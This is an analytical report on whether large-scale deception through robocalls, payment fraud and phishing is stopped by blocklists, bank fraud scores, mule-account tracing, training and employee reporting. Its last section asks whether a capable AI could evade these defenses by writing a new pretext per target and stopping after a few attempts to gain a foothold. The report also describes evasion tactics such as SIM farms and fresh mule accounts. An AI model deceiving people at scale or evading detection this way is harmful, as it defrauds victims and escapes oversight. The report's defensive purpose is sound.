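In February 2026 one campaign made about 70 million calls in the name of "Crestwood Loan Advisors". The recording offered an unsecured $70,000 loan with payments of about $400 a month. The campaign used more than 50,000 numbers and made an average of about 1,400 calls from each, far fewer than the 5,000 in the auto-warranty case. A blocklist that needs a few hundred complaints before blocking a number would have caught many of these numbers late or not at all.

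Enterprise Security Tech reports that the campaign reused the same message, which gave a toll-free number for calling back. An audio fingerprint can match such a recording whatever number it comes from, and investigators can ask who pays for the toll-free line, but the campaign still made 70 million calls.

A similar campaign for "Silver Oak Loans" followed in June, with well over 30 million calls from tens of thousands of numbers. In July, another loan campaign made more than 40 million calls from thousands of numbers. YouMail considers these calls at least illegal telemarketing, and possibly fraud.

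### Where robocallers get their numbers

Spoofing a number is free, but a caller who controls real numbers can receive return calls and may get a better attestation. In a document for its December 2025 meeting, the FCC noted that bad actors obtain large quantities of numbers to avoid robocall defenses.

SIM farms are another source. They use SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and let someone place calls through them remotely. This makes calls from abroad look like calls from local cell phones. Because the calls start inside a carrier's trusted network, they can receive an A attestation. Of the calls tagged as spam, TNS linked roughly 15% to SIM farms. In September 2025 the US Secret Service reported that it had dismantled a large network of SIM farms. Carriers can look for signs such as a device switching rapidly between SIM cards, but a caller can reduce the risk of detection by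 placing fewer calls from each card.

Regulators have started to restrict the supply of phone numbers. In December 2025, the FCC (2025) tightened its rules for internet phone companies that get US numbers directly instead of through another carrier. In March 2026, it proposed rules on how companies use, report and resell their numbers, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted NPRM Revising Numbering Policies to Combat Robocalls* (2026). Each extra reseller makes it harder to learn who is using a number.

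On November 19, 2026, the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). The decision also restricts internet phone companies that use Huawei or ZTE equipment, according to KFBK News Radio's *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026), and the FCC is considering whether to revoke authorizations it has already granted.

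The FCC gave both robocalls and national security as reasons for the decision. China's commerce ministry replied that it had no factual basis (The Straits Times, *China slams ‘malicious’ US ban on telecom firms’ phone number access*, 2026). The vote is too recent to have had a measurable effect on robocalls. Any effect will depend on how many robocallers got their numbers through these companies and how easily they can get them elsewhere.

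### AI voices on real calls

Criminals already use AI voices in robocalls, but there appears to be no public count of these calls. The scams TNS tracked in the first half of 2026 included calls in the cloned voices of relatives and AI-scripted calls about fake tax refunds. TNS, which sells protection against such calls, gives no figures for either. AARP (2026), an organization for older Americans, also says criminals use AI-generated voices to make robocalls more convincing. YouMail's monthly categories do not separate AI voices from ordinary recordings.

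In the best-known case, the consultant Steve Kramer arranged robocalls to New Hampshire voters in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice. The FCC later fined him $6 million. It also ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need consent to use them. The ruling gives the FCC grounds to act against callers who break this rule, but it does not help the agency identify them.

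Existing defenses work about as well against a cloned voice if every call plays the same recording. An AI that can hold a conversation would change more. The loan campaigns asked people to press a key to reach a representative, so they needed staff to complete the deception. A conversational AI would replace those staff. It could also say something different on every call, so audio fingerprinting would have no repeated recording to match. Volunteers in experiments have given information to such callers, but the robocall statistics don't measure how often people do so outside experiments.

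### One operation or many

The auto-warranty network had enough caller IDs to make a million calls without using any of them twice. If an AI made that many calls, each with a new caller ID and a different script, neither blocking numbers nor matching recordings would link them. But the calls would still have to enter the telephone network through a carrier or SIM farm.

A few shared carriers could be enough to expose a robocall operation. A complaint about three calls to Blue-Grace led the FCC to four other schemes on the same route, and one order could close that route to all five. If the calls came through 100 unconnected carriers, however, investigators would need 100 tracebacks, and the one for Blue-Grace took nearly four months to produce a warning letter. Attackers are therefore limited by the number of separate carriers that will take their calls with little scrutiny. Nobody seems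 to have published an estimate of that number.

The loan campaigns come closest to testing whether defenders can stop robocalls. They may come from one operation that keeps changing its name, which defenders had still not stopped five months after the Crestwood calls. They may instead come from several operations with the same idea, so that stopping one would not stop the others. The call counts do not measure how many people lost money.

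## Do fraud checks stop what gets past the victim?

A thief who tricks a payroll clerk into revealing her bank password still has to sign in as her, send her money to an account he controls and move it on before her bank can get it back. Banks check for fraud at each of these steps. In 2025, British banks stopped 70p of every £1 that thieves tried to take without the customer's approval, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The checks are weaker when the customer is tricked into making the payment herself.

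### How a bank scores a payment

Suppose the thief tries to send £3,000 from the clerk's account. Before the money leaves, the bank's software compares the payment with her habits and with earlier frauds. It typically considers:

- how large the payment is, and how many others she has made in the past hour
- whether she has ever paid this recipient before
- whether the request comes from her usual device and location
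- whether the device or the receiving account has links to earlier frauds

The software combines these into a score. The bank lets a low-scoring payment through, asks for more proof if the score is higher, and holds or refuses the riskiest payments. Some banks also measure how a customer types and moves around the app, since a thief with the right password may still do these differently.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, found that some firms had replaced simple limits on payment amounts with this kind of score. Specialist staff also phone customers about risky payments. They call this "breaking the spell", because the customer often still believes the scammer.

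### Why most alarms are false

Fraud is rare, which limits what any fraud score can do. In the year from October 2024, scams took about £116 of every £1 million that people sent over Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system. If scam payments are about the same size as others, about 116 payments in a million are scams.

In the table, a bank's score flags 90% of scams and 1% of honest payments. The last row keeps only the flagged payments whose receiving account is also linked to earlier fraud, which is true of half the scams and 1 in 200 of the honest payments. These rates are all invented.

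| | Scams | Honest payments |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 116 | 999,884 |
| Flagged by the score | 104 | 9,999 |
| Flagged, and the receiving account has links to fraud | 52 | 50 |

Using the score alone, the bank would hold up 96 honest payments for every scam it caught. With information about the receiving account's links, half of its alarms are correct, but it now misses more than half of the scams. A thief who uses a new account for each theft leaves no such links, so the bank has only the score.

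A higher volume of scams also helps the bank by making a larger share of its alarms correct. If scams became ten times as common, about 1 in 11 alarms from the same score would be correct, compared with 1 in 97 before. The bank could then justify holding more payments. But it would also miss ten times as many scams unless it improved the score.

### Mule accounts

The receiving account often belongs to a money mule, someone who lets criminals pass stolen money through it. Some mules do this for a fee, and others are scam victims themselves. Criminals also open accounts under false identities. The money may pass through several accounts before it leaves the banking system.

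If 20 victims at 20 banks each pay the same mule account, each victim's bank has a record of only one odd payment, while the mule's bank has a record of money arriving from 20 strangers and leaving within minutes. Reusing the account therefore links the thefts, even if the pretexts were very different.

Criminals seem to find enough accounts anyway. Frontier Economics counted about 34,700 scam payments a month over Faster Payments, or about 416,000 a year. UK Finance's intelligence unit recorded 12,438 disrupted mules in 2025, about one for every 33 scam payments. Banks probably closed other accounts the unit did not count, but these figures are not evidence that mules typically last only one or two payments.

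Some firms are much easier for criminals to use than others. Before the rules changed in 2024, scam money made up 25 to 40 times as large a share of incoming transfers at the worst firms as at the best. The regulator's performance data cover the 14 largest banking groups and, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), 11 smaller firms that were among the top 20 receivers of fraud.

Banks could find money mules sooner by sharing data as payments happen. Frontier Economics reports that this remains difficult because sharing helps little until most firms take part, small firms doubt it is worth the cost, and efforts to make it compulsory have stalled.

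Speed matters because stolen money is hard to recover. Sending firms in the UK got back 16% of the money in claims that qualified for a refund. The FBI's recovery team froze 58% of the money in the attempted thefts it handled in 2025 ($679 million of $1.16 billion), according to the news site Security Point Break (2026). But the team handled only 3,900 incidents, averaging about $300,000 each, and victims of such large thefts may notice and report them faster than other victims do.

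### When the victim approves the payment

Banks call a payment unauthorized if a criminal makes it, and authorized if the criminal tricks the customer into making it. The table combines UK Finance's figures for 2025 with those for the first half of 2026 from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

| UK payment fraud | Losses | Cases | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
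| Unauthorized, 2025 | £703.4m | 3,814,128 | £184 |
| Authorized, 2025 | £576.4m | 248,070 | £2,324 |
| Unauthorized, first half of 2026 | £343.5m | 1.64 million | £209 |
| Authorized, first half of 2026 | £316m | 138,345 | £2,284 |

Nearly all unauthorized cases involve payment cards. Many still begin with social engineering, in which criminals persuade people to read out one-time passcodes from their bank. There were 44% more card fraud cases in 2025 than in 2018, but total losses were 11% lower, and losses per £100 spent on cards fell from 7.0p to 5.7p. UK Finance credits passcodes and similar checks with reducing the average loss. Thieves may also have chosen smaller purchases to avoid being noticed, which would be an effect of the scoring.

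So card thieves are succeeding more often but earning less in total. Of the payment figures, these are the best evidence for the skeptics' view of scale, though they cover theft with stolen card details rather than persuasion alone.

Losses from authorized fraud, by contrast, rose 19% in 2025. Banks have much less to detect in these cases because the real customer is using her own phone and password. She may also ignore warnings because she trusts the scammer more than a message on a screen.

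How well fraud checks work depends on the kind of lie. In some scams, the customer means to pay someone genuine, such as a supplier, but the criminal gives her his own account details. A service called Confirmation of Payee can catch this by comparing the name she enters with the name on the account. Losses from this group of scams, which includes fake invoices and messages from fake bosses, were about £139 million in 2025, just under a quarter of all losses from payments that customers authorized. In 2020 the share was over half.

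In the other group, the customer pays the person she intended to pay, but the investment, romance or product is fake, so a name check doesn't help. Investment scams also often start with small payments so that later, larger ones to the same recipient look less unusual. Losses from this group rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million. UK Finance cautions that victims may take years to recognize such scams, so some of the 2025 losses come from earlier deceptions.

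US losses show a similar imbalance. Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to online crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion of this (The Record's *FBI: Cyber fraud surges to $17.6 billion in losses*), whereas criminals stole $359.7 million by taking over accounts (Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026)). These totals come from complaints to the FBI. People whose banks refund them have less reason to complain, so the true gap may be smaller.

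### What happened when UK banks had to pay

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most consumers who fall for authorized fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that received the money pays half of the refund, which gives it a reason to look for money mules. In the first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the money in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026).

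Frontier Economics estimates that scam losses over Faster Payments were 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023, a drop of £73 million a year. The Payment Systems Regulator presents this as a result of its policy, but Frontier Economics concludes only that the rules were a key driver, because they applied to every firm at once and left no unaffected group for comparison.

Its main evidence is that the five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. This fits the theory that liability made firms act, and several firms said in interviews that it had. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to have better ones in the next anyway, and the firms with the highest rates also had the most room to improve.

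Some criminals probably switched to foreign accounts, which the rules don't cover. Losses from authorized payments to those accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. That increase is more than half the size of the £73 million drop, although the two figures cover different periods and nobody knows how much of the increase the rules caused.

UK Finance's 19% rise and Frontier Economics' 21% fall can both be correct. Frontier Economics counted scams by payment date and left out those reported more than six months later. UK Finance counts a claim when the bank closes it, and investment scams may take 18 months on average to be reported. Late reporting is a less convincing explanation for the 25% year-on-year rise in authorized fraud cases in the first half of 2026. About 69% of the cases in that period were purchase scams, which people usually notice when the goods don't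 arrive, so some of the rise is probably new fraud.

A refund also doesn't reduce the criminal's profit, which in Herley's profit condition falls only if the bank blocks the payment or recovers the money. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the regulator planned to consult in December 2026 on changes to the rules because refunds still vary between firms.

### Three banks behind the spam trade

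Criminals who sell goods need a bank that accepts card payments, and in 2010 very few banks would take them as customers. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months and grouped the websites by the organization behind them. Then they placed more than 100 orders for pills, replica watches and software, using a new prepaid Visa card each time so that the card issuer could tell them which bank had taken the money.

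The 76 purchases for which bank records were obtained went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised each seller.

Other parts of the business were easy to replace. A web address could cost less than $1, and a spammer could rent a server for as little as $30 a month. But opening an account to accept cards took days or weeks, and the researchers found no provider that would do it in under five days. They proposed that American card issuers refuse payments to the banks involved. A few test purchases could update this blocklist faster than sellers could find new banks.

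Drug and software companies soon tried something similar. They placed test orders with sellers of counterfeits, then complained to the card network, which pressured the seller's bank. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales organizations over two years, using 429 successful test orders. Nearly every account that drew a complaint fell out of use within 30 days. The table shows the result of the next purchase from the same organization after one of its accounts fell out of use.

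| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

A complaint usually led the bank to drop the seller, who often also lost a large sum that the bank had held back to cover refunds. But the share of sellers who could no longer take payments was barely higher than among sellers without a complaint.

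Counterfeit software was the exception, because one manufacturer pursued every seller it could find and complained about each new account they opened. Most of the trade collapsed within weeks. A Latvian bank that some of the sellers used failed at around the same time, so the complaints may not have been the only cause. Pharmacies faced less thorough campaigns, and many survived.

Some surviving sellers stopped selling the complaining company's products, and many pharmacies disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. Others tried to spot investigators by phoning new customers or asking for identity documents, but these checks also blocked genuine customers. After one pharmacy began to require photo identification, a marketer who worked for it said only about 10% of his orders went through. By 2016, according to McCoy (2016), payment companies serving these sellers were sharing blacklists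 of suspected test buyers.

Today's investment scams rely less on card payments. Americans lost $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency schemes in 2025, according to Security Boulevard. A criminal can receive cryptocurrency without a merchant account that Visa could close.

### When the attacker wants access

An attacker who wants a hospital's patient records doesn't need a mule or a merchant account. Once he has copied the files, nobody can freeze them or take them back. His attempts never lead to a shared receiving account, so defenders lose the best place to link them. They have to stop him when he signs in or uses his access.

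Sign-in checks work much like payment scores. They flag a new device, an unusual country or a burst of failed attempts, and they have the same problem with false alarms. If 1,000 employees each sign in five times a day, the hospital has 110,000 sign-ins in a month of 22 working days. A check that wrongly flags 1% of them produces 1,100 false alarms, when there may be only one intruder. Security staff could not investigate them all, but the system could ask for further proof of identity at each flagged sign-in.

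These checks are also harder to improve. Bank customers notice missing money and complain, which gives the bank examples of fraud to learn from. A hospital may never find out that someone has copied its records.

The further proof is often a one-time code, which an attacker can talk an employee into revealing, as card thieves do. Phishing-resistant authentication leaves the employee with no password or code to give away. When she registers a passkey or a hardware security key, her device creates a secret key that works only for the hospital's real web address. At each sign-in, the hospital's system sends a random number, and the device signs it with the secret key. A fake login page has a different address, so the device will not use the key there, however convincing the email was.

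This protection does not depend on linking attempts or on anyone reporting them. An attacker who sends a million tailored emails that lead to fake login pages gets no further than one who sends ten. Either one has to find another way in, such as persuading the help desk to register a new device, using an older login method that the hospital has left switched on, or stealing the session of someone who has already signed in.

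An attacker can also persuade an employee to export the records herself. Like an authorized payment, the export comes from the right person on the right device, so a stronger login doesn't stop it. The hospital can limit how many records one account may export in a day, as a bank limits transfers, and require a second person to approve large exports.

Requiring a second person's approval adds a check, but often not an independent one, because the approver hears the request from a colleague he trusts. If the attacker fools the colleague one time in ten and the approver accepts half of the false requests she passes on, the attacker's chance of success is one in twenty. Approvers face the base-rate problem too, because someone who sees 2,000 honest requests for every false one has little reason to suspect the next.

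## Do people become harder to fool as attempts multiply?

As people receive more attempts at deception, they may get better at recognizing them, or they may tire and pay less attention. They may also withdraw from a channel, for example by no longer answering unknown callers. In the largest field experiments, training barely reduced the share of people who clicked on phishing emails. The few who report an attack can do more good, because their reports may protect everyone else.

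### Why rare attacks are easier to miss

People tend to miss a rare signal more often than a common one, even when they are looking for it. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested it in *Hacking The Human* by having each participant handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of each participant's emails (3, 15 or 60 attacks), and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock conclude that a better filter leaves people worse at catching the attacks it misses.

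The experiment had only 33 participants, all students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology*. If the three groups were equal in size, the 1% group faced only about 33 attacks in total, too few to measure the effect precisely. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, also found that people can become worse at telling phishing from legitimate email when phishing is rare. But their participants were overconfident and did little better than chance in all three experiments.

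Practice can help people detect phishing in the laboratory. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, found that people who saw phishing more often during training became better at distinguishing it from legitimate email. Their response bias, meaning how readily they call any email phishing, also changed. Someone who just becomes more suspicious of every email will catch more phishing but also reject more legitimate email.

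Phishing is far rarer in a real inbox than in these experiments. The eight simulated phishing emails sent over 15 months in *Phishing in Organizations* would be about 1 in 2,000 of the emails received by an employee who gets 50 per working day. An attacker who sends one email to each of a million people barely changes that proportion for any of them, so they get almost no practice at spotting phishing. If he instead sends 1,000 emails to each of 20 administrators, they will get a lot of practice.

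### What months of exercises teach

Ho and colleagues randomly divided the employees of UC San Diego Health into five groups. Those in the control group saw an error page if they clicked on a simulated phishing email, while the others saw one of four kinds of training page. Over eight months, the trained groups' click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the relative reduction at about 9.5%, which an attacker could offset by sending roughly a tenth more messages. The attacker could gain far more by choosing a better pretext, since click rates varied widely from one email to another.

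The effect is small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. Those who finished an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to fall for a later email than those who had not. However, employees chose whether to finish, so the lesson may not have caused all of the difference.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, training seems to have backfired. Half the participants were assigned to see a training page if they fell for an email, and that half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. The page may have made some employees feel too safe. Of the survey respondents who remembered it, 43% said it had made them feel safe, but only 151 people completed the survey. Rozema and Davis found no significant effect, with click rates of 10.5% for trained employees and 9.8% for untrained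 ones.

Warnings worked much better than lessons. In *Phishing in Organizations*, a banner saying that an email looked suspicious reduced clicks by about two-thirds. But the company put these banners only on its simulated phishing, so employees may have learned that a banner meant a test. A real filter also has to flag an email as suspicious before it can add a warning, and the one in Braunschweig flagged almost none.

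The control groups in these trials also received simulated phishing, so the trials measured the effect of lessons, not of exposure alone. But exposure did not make people immune. Hundreds of employees at UC San Diego Health avoided seven simulated emails and then clicked on the eighth.

The trials also used generic phishing, and each took place in a single organization. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (Braun, 2025) compared organizations across industries and found that results from one or two organizations do not generalize. For example, Rozema and Davis found that click rates rose from 7.0% for easy-to-spot emails to 15.0% for hard ones, whereas Braun found that difficulty, measured on the same scale, did not significantly predict risky behavior.

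### Wearing people down

Ho and colleagues found no sign that employees tired of the training, as they completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones. But the employees received only one simulated email a month, which is a light load.

Heavier email loads affect how people read. Russello and Lottridge (2024) asked 26 people to manage 45 emails, four of them phishing, in 30 minutes. Under a high workload, participants spent half as much time reading email. The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect on how many people fell for the phishing. Sarno and Neider found that a high email load could reduce accuracy, but half of the emails in their test were phishing.

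Some attackers tire people out on purpose. In prompt bombing, a criminal who already has a password sends its owner one login request after another, hoping she will approve one to make them stop. The security company DomainTools, citing Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, says the tactic appeared in 14% of social engineering incidents.

*2026 Verizon DBIR* (Ucar, 2026) describes a related trick in which attackers sign an employee up for so many mailing lists that her inbox becomes unusable. One of them then poses as the IT department on Microsoft Teams and offers to fix the problem if she shares her screen. The flood of email makes the offer believable, but it also gives defenders something to detect, since software can easily count login requests or new subscriptions and block them after the first few.

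### Colleagues as an alarm

In *Phishing in Organizations*, 29% of participants reported at least one suspicious email, and participants reported 9.4% of the simulated phishing emails. Office workers who often used computers reported 22%, while employees who mostly used one specialized program, such as shop staff, reported 7.6%. About 10% of the reports came within five minutes of delivery and 30% to 40% within half an hour. People kept reporting at a steady rate for all 15 months.

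Rozema and Davis measured similar reporting speeds at their company. Half of the reports arrived within 21 minutes, but it took almost 19 hours for 90% to arrive. When someone reported an email template before anyone clicked, the first report typically came about 30 minutes before the first click. They conclude that the response would probably have to be automatic to use that time.

Victims can also report phishing emails, but few do. In *Phishing in Organizations*, only 6% of those who entered a password or enabled a malicious attachment reported the email immediately afterward. NINJIO's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigation Report* (2026) puts the median time between a phishing email and a typed password at under 60 seconds, though that figure may come from an earlier year's data. Victims usually realize their mistake too late to protect their own passwords, but reporting the email could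 still help their colleagues.

Employee reporting works best against phishing emails sent in many similar copies. During the last five months of the experiment, employees' reports uncovered 252 real phishing campaigns containing 28,830 similar emails, or about 114 per campaign. If each recipient has a 9.4% chance of reporting an email, 100 copies will almost certainly produce at least one report. The chance falls to 39% for five copies and 9.4% for an email written for one person. It may be lower still if the tailored message is convincing, and even a prompt report helps nobody else unless defenders can link it to other attempts. Rozema and Davis likewise doubt how useful their measure of early reports would be against spear phishing.

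Training may improve reporting more than it reduces clicking. DomainTools, again citing Verizon, gives a reporting rate of 21% among recently trained employees and 5% among others, with little difference in clicks. Companies that train often may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the gap in reporting. In the randomized trial by Rozema and Davis, reporting rates were 9.7% with training and 8.9% without, a much smaller difference that was not significant.

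Newer figures cover clicks but not reports. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the median click rate in simulations by phone or text message was 40% higher than by email. Ucar, whose company supplied some of the data, gives the rates as about 2% for phone and text and about 1.4% for email. The phone and text figure is based on only 35 campaigns.

Decarne, of the email security company Mimecast, says Verizon found twice as much AI-assisted text in malicious emails but no measured rise in phishing success. This is mildly reassuring about AI-written phishing so far, though the AI-assisted text may have been no more persuasive than the text it replaced.

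### The cost of false alarms

Reports of suspicious emails take time to check, and many are wrong. *Phishing in Organizations* gives an accuracy of 68%, but that figure seems to include the simulated emails, which were phishing by design. Of the 7,191 other emails reported, 49% were harmless, 33% were spam or unwanted newsletters, and about 18% were more dangerous.

Software made this manageable by checking every report first. More than 21,000 employees had a reporting button, but staff had to decide only 689 cases in 15 months, about 1.5 a day. If reports rose a hundredfold and the software resolved no greater share of them, staff would have to decide about 150 a day.

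Attackers could exploit this bottleneck. Paubox describes a tactic in which they send a large wave of crude phishing emails, which employees report, and hide a few targeted messages in or around it. The crude emails don't need to fool anyone if they keep analysts busy while a payroll clerk reads a targeted one. Checking the most dangerous-looking emails first would help, but a well-written targeted email may look like one of the least dangerous.

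Filters can also block reports of phishing. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026), from an industry group that collects these reports, explains that mail systems sometimes recognize phishing emails as harmful and stop people from forwarding them. The number of email campaigns reported to APWG fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second. Such large swings make the count a poor guide to how much phishing people receive.

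### A common pool of victims

Herley and his Microsoft colleague Dinei Florêncio argued in *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008) that phishers resemble fishing crews who share the same waters. Anyone can join, and each catch leaves less for the others. More people take up phishing until the average phisher earns no more than he could elsewhere. By then, the whole group may be taking less than it would if everyone sent fewer messages.

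A simple model shows how depletion limits volume. Suppose each person receives a attempts a year, and each attempt fools a susceptible person with chance c. A victim then becomes too wary to fool for T years. Once the number of people leaving the pool equals the number returning, the share who are still susceptible is

1 / (1 + a·c·T)

With c at 1% and T at five years, the results are as follows.

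| Attempts per person per year | Still susceptible | Success rate per attempt | Successes per 100 people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 0.67% | 6.7 |
| 100 | 17% | 0.17% | 16.7 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.02% | 19.6 |

In this model, a hundredfold increase in attempts only triples the number of successes, which can never exceed 20 per 100 people per year. The model is more favorable to attackers than the fishing comparison because total successes never fall.

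Tailoring makes messages more persuasive, which raises c, so each message drains the pool faster. But it also makes them more varied, and a person who has learned to distrust fake invoices may still trust a fake conference invitation. If variety cuts T to one year, 100 attempts per person produce 50 successes per 100 people instead of 17.

Phishing exercises offer some evidence that being fooled hardly makes people warier, or that the wariness fades quickly. In *Phishing in Organizations*, slightly more employees clicked repeatedly than chance would predict, whereas fewer should have done so if the first click had made them more careful. But those clicks did the employees no harm, and someone who has lost her savings would probably be far more careful.

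The size of the pool of susceptible people also depends on the pretexts. Sutter (2022) found that 66% of users never fell for phishing that asked for their passwords in 12 weeks of simulations. At UC San Diego Health, only 44% of employees avoided clicking for eight months. The two studies counted different results, but the range of click rates within the hospital experiment also suggests that a new pretext can fool people whom earlier ones did not. Tailored pretexts would therefore probably deplete the pool more slowly per success, though none of these exercises sent people a long series of them.

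### When people stop answering

People who stop responding to strangers are protected even if they can't recognize a lie. In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, about eight in ten Americans said they generally did not answer cell phone calls from unknown numbers. If they behave as they say, a caller needs about five times as many calls to reach the same number of people. That is a small obstacle for a machine, but a serious one for a doctor's office calling with a test result or a bank warning a customer about a fraudulent payment.

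Distrust also causes problems inside organizations. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* canceled a simulated email from its chief executive because it caused too much confusion. If employees treated every message from an executive as possible fraud, they would have to verify many honest requests.

Attackers can also follow people to the channels they still trust. In a survey of security teams described in Paubox's *phishing costs less per message but more overall*, 65.4% reported attacks through workplace chat services such as Teams and Slack, up from roughly 40% in 2022. Some people's jobs also prevent them from ignoring unfamiliar contacts. A help desk, for example, has to answer employees who have lost their phones and are calling from unfamiliar numbers, and criminals pose as those employees to get passwords reset.

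## Would a capable AI escape the countermeasures that caught spammers?

Spammers and robocallers were detectable mainly because they repeated themselves. A capable AI could write a new pretext for each target and finish before investigators react. If its goal were a foothold rather than income, it could also stop after a few attempts. Each of these differences makes the history of spam a weaker guide to whether such an AI would be caught. But defenders now have AI too, which Storm's owners never faced.

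### How much malicious email AI already writes

Varied wording is the easiest difference to measure, because attackers already use language models to write email. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) analyzed hundreds of thousands of spam and malicious emails that the security company Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

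Nobody can be certain whether a person or a model wrote a given email. ChatGPT only came out in November 2022, so the researchers assumed that people had written all earlier emails. They used the rate at which their software wrongly attributed those emails to AI to judge how far to trust it on newer ones. The method would overcount AI-written emails if people have since started to write more like chatbots.

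Hao and colleagues estimate that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51% of the spam and about 14% of the business email compromise. The gap makes sense, since a criminal who sends a few short emails to finance chiefs saves little time by automating the writing. Both shares have probably grown since. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry report that found AI-generated content in 82.6% of phishing emails, though that figure covers a different kind of email and may include some that AI only edited.

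Attackers have made only modest use of this ability. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than those written by people, but conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded versions of a single message, and the attackers seemed to be testing which version worked best, as advertisers do. Hao told Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that attackers were mostly improving their emails rather than changing their strategies.

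Rewording one pretext many times produces far less variety than writing millions of different pretexts. The study also can't show whether varied emails get past filters more often, because it included only emails that Barracuda had detected.

### What rewording does to filters

A fingerprint can match two emails that differ by a few words. But if a model sends the payroll clerk a conference invitation and her colleague an unpaid invoice, the emails share no text for a fingerprint to match, and a filter that checks only the text has to classify each one separately.

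Filters seem to catch phishing less well when AI wrote the email. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten phishing detectors, five from universities and five from industry, on public collections of email. Nine of the ten scored worse on AI-written emails than on human-written ones. The best detector's score fell from 0.78 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. When only the model writing the emails changed, that detector's score ranged from 0.19 to 0.64.

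Chen and colleagues do not attribute the whole drop to AI authorship, because the collections differed in other ways too. But they found a likely cause in persuasive language, which is noticeably more common in human-written phishing than in honest email written by humans. AI makes both kinds more persuasive, and in AI-written email most of the difference disappeared or reversed. If office workers keep using AI to write their own email, style will probably become an even less reliable sign of phishing.

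A small test can hide this weakness. Teesside University reports that a detector based on writing style was 96% accurate, but on only 63 emails. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the same detector scored between 0 and 0.23 on several sets of emails that AI had written or reworded.

Good data support the claim that varied wording weakens filters that analyze text. Varied wording has much less effect on defenses that use other clues.

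### Traces that remain when the words change

Every message has a source and usually has to direct the target somewhere, however it is worded. The table lists what can still link differently worded attempts. The entries on timing and targets are judgments, while the others draw on the campaigns against email users, phone users and bank customers described earlier.

| Trace | What it can link | How scarce it is |
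|---|---|---|
| Web domain | Emails with the same sender or link | Cheap, at $10 or less |
| Phone number | Calls from the same number | Cheap, with tens of thousands in some campaigns |
| Email account with a good reputation | Everything sent from it | Scarcer, because each has to be stolen or built up |
| Carrier that accepts suspicious calls | Calls that take the same route | Probably scarce, but nobody has published a count |
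| Account that receives the money | Payments from different victims | Scarce for card payments, less so for transfers |
| Timing | Attempts that start or change together | Costs the attacker only speed to vary |
| Choice of targets | Approaches to people with the same access | Fixed by what the attacker wants |

An attacker can replace a blocked domain for a few dollars, but if he wants access to a particular system, he has to target the people who can open it. Suppose only 20 administrators can, and five of them hear from friendly strangers in the same month. One stranger offers a job, another wants an interview and a third has a question about an old project. No filter would match those messages, but a security team that heard about all five might well become suspicious. This depends on the administrators mentioning the messages, and there seems to be no published test of how often they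 would.

Defenders can also group messages by pretext. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses a language model to label malicious emails by type. The labels showed that many posed as sales offers, so the company gathered such emails from across its customers to study them. Cloudflare gives no false alarm rate, which matters because honest salespeople send very similar emails.

Investigators have also found more specific links. In one case, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages (OpenAI, 2025). In another, scammers invented at least six law firms to defraud people who had already lost money to scams, and sometimes reused the same "attorney" at several of the firms (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, 2026). A careful AI might avoid such mistakes, so these cases are better evidence about human criminals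 than about an AI that coordinates its attempts.

### Checking who the sender claims to be

Some new detectors look for a false claim instead of suspicious wording. Liu and colleagues built a program called PiMRef that works in three steps:

1. It finds the organization the sender claims to represent, such as the organizer of the clerk's payroll conference.
2. It looks up that organization's official email domains and compares them with the sender's address.
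3. It checks whether the email asks the recipient to do something, such as follow a link.

If the address doesn't match and the email asks for action, the program raises an alarm. A model can reword the invitation many times, but the mismatch remains as long as the email claims to come from the organizer.

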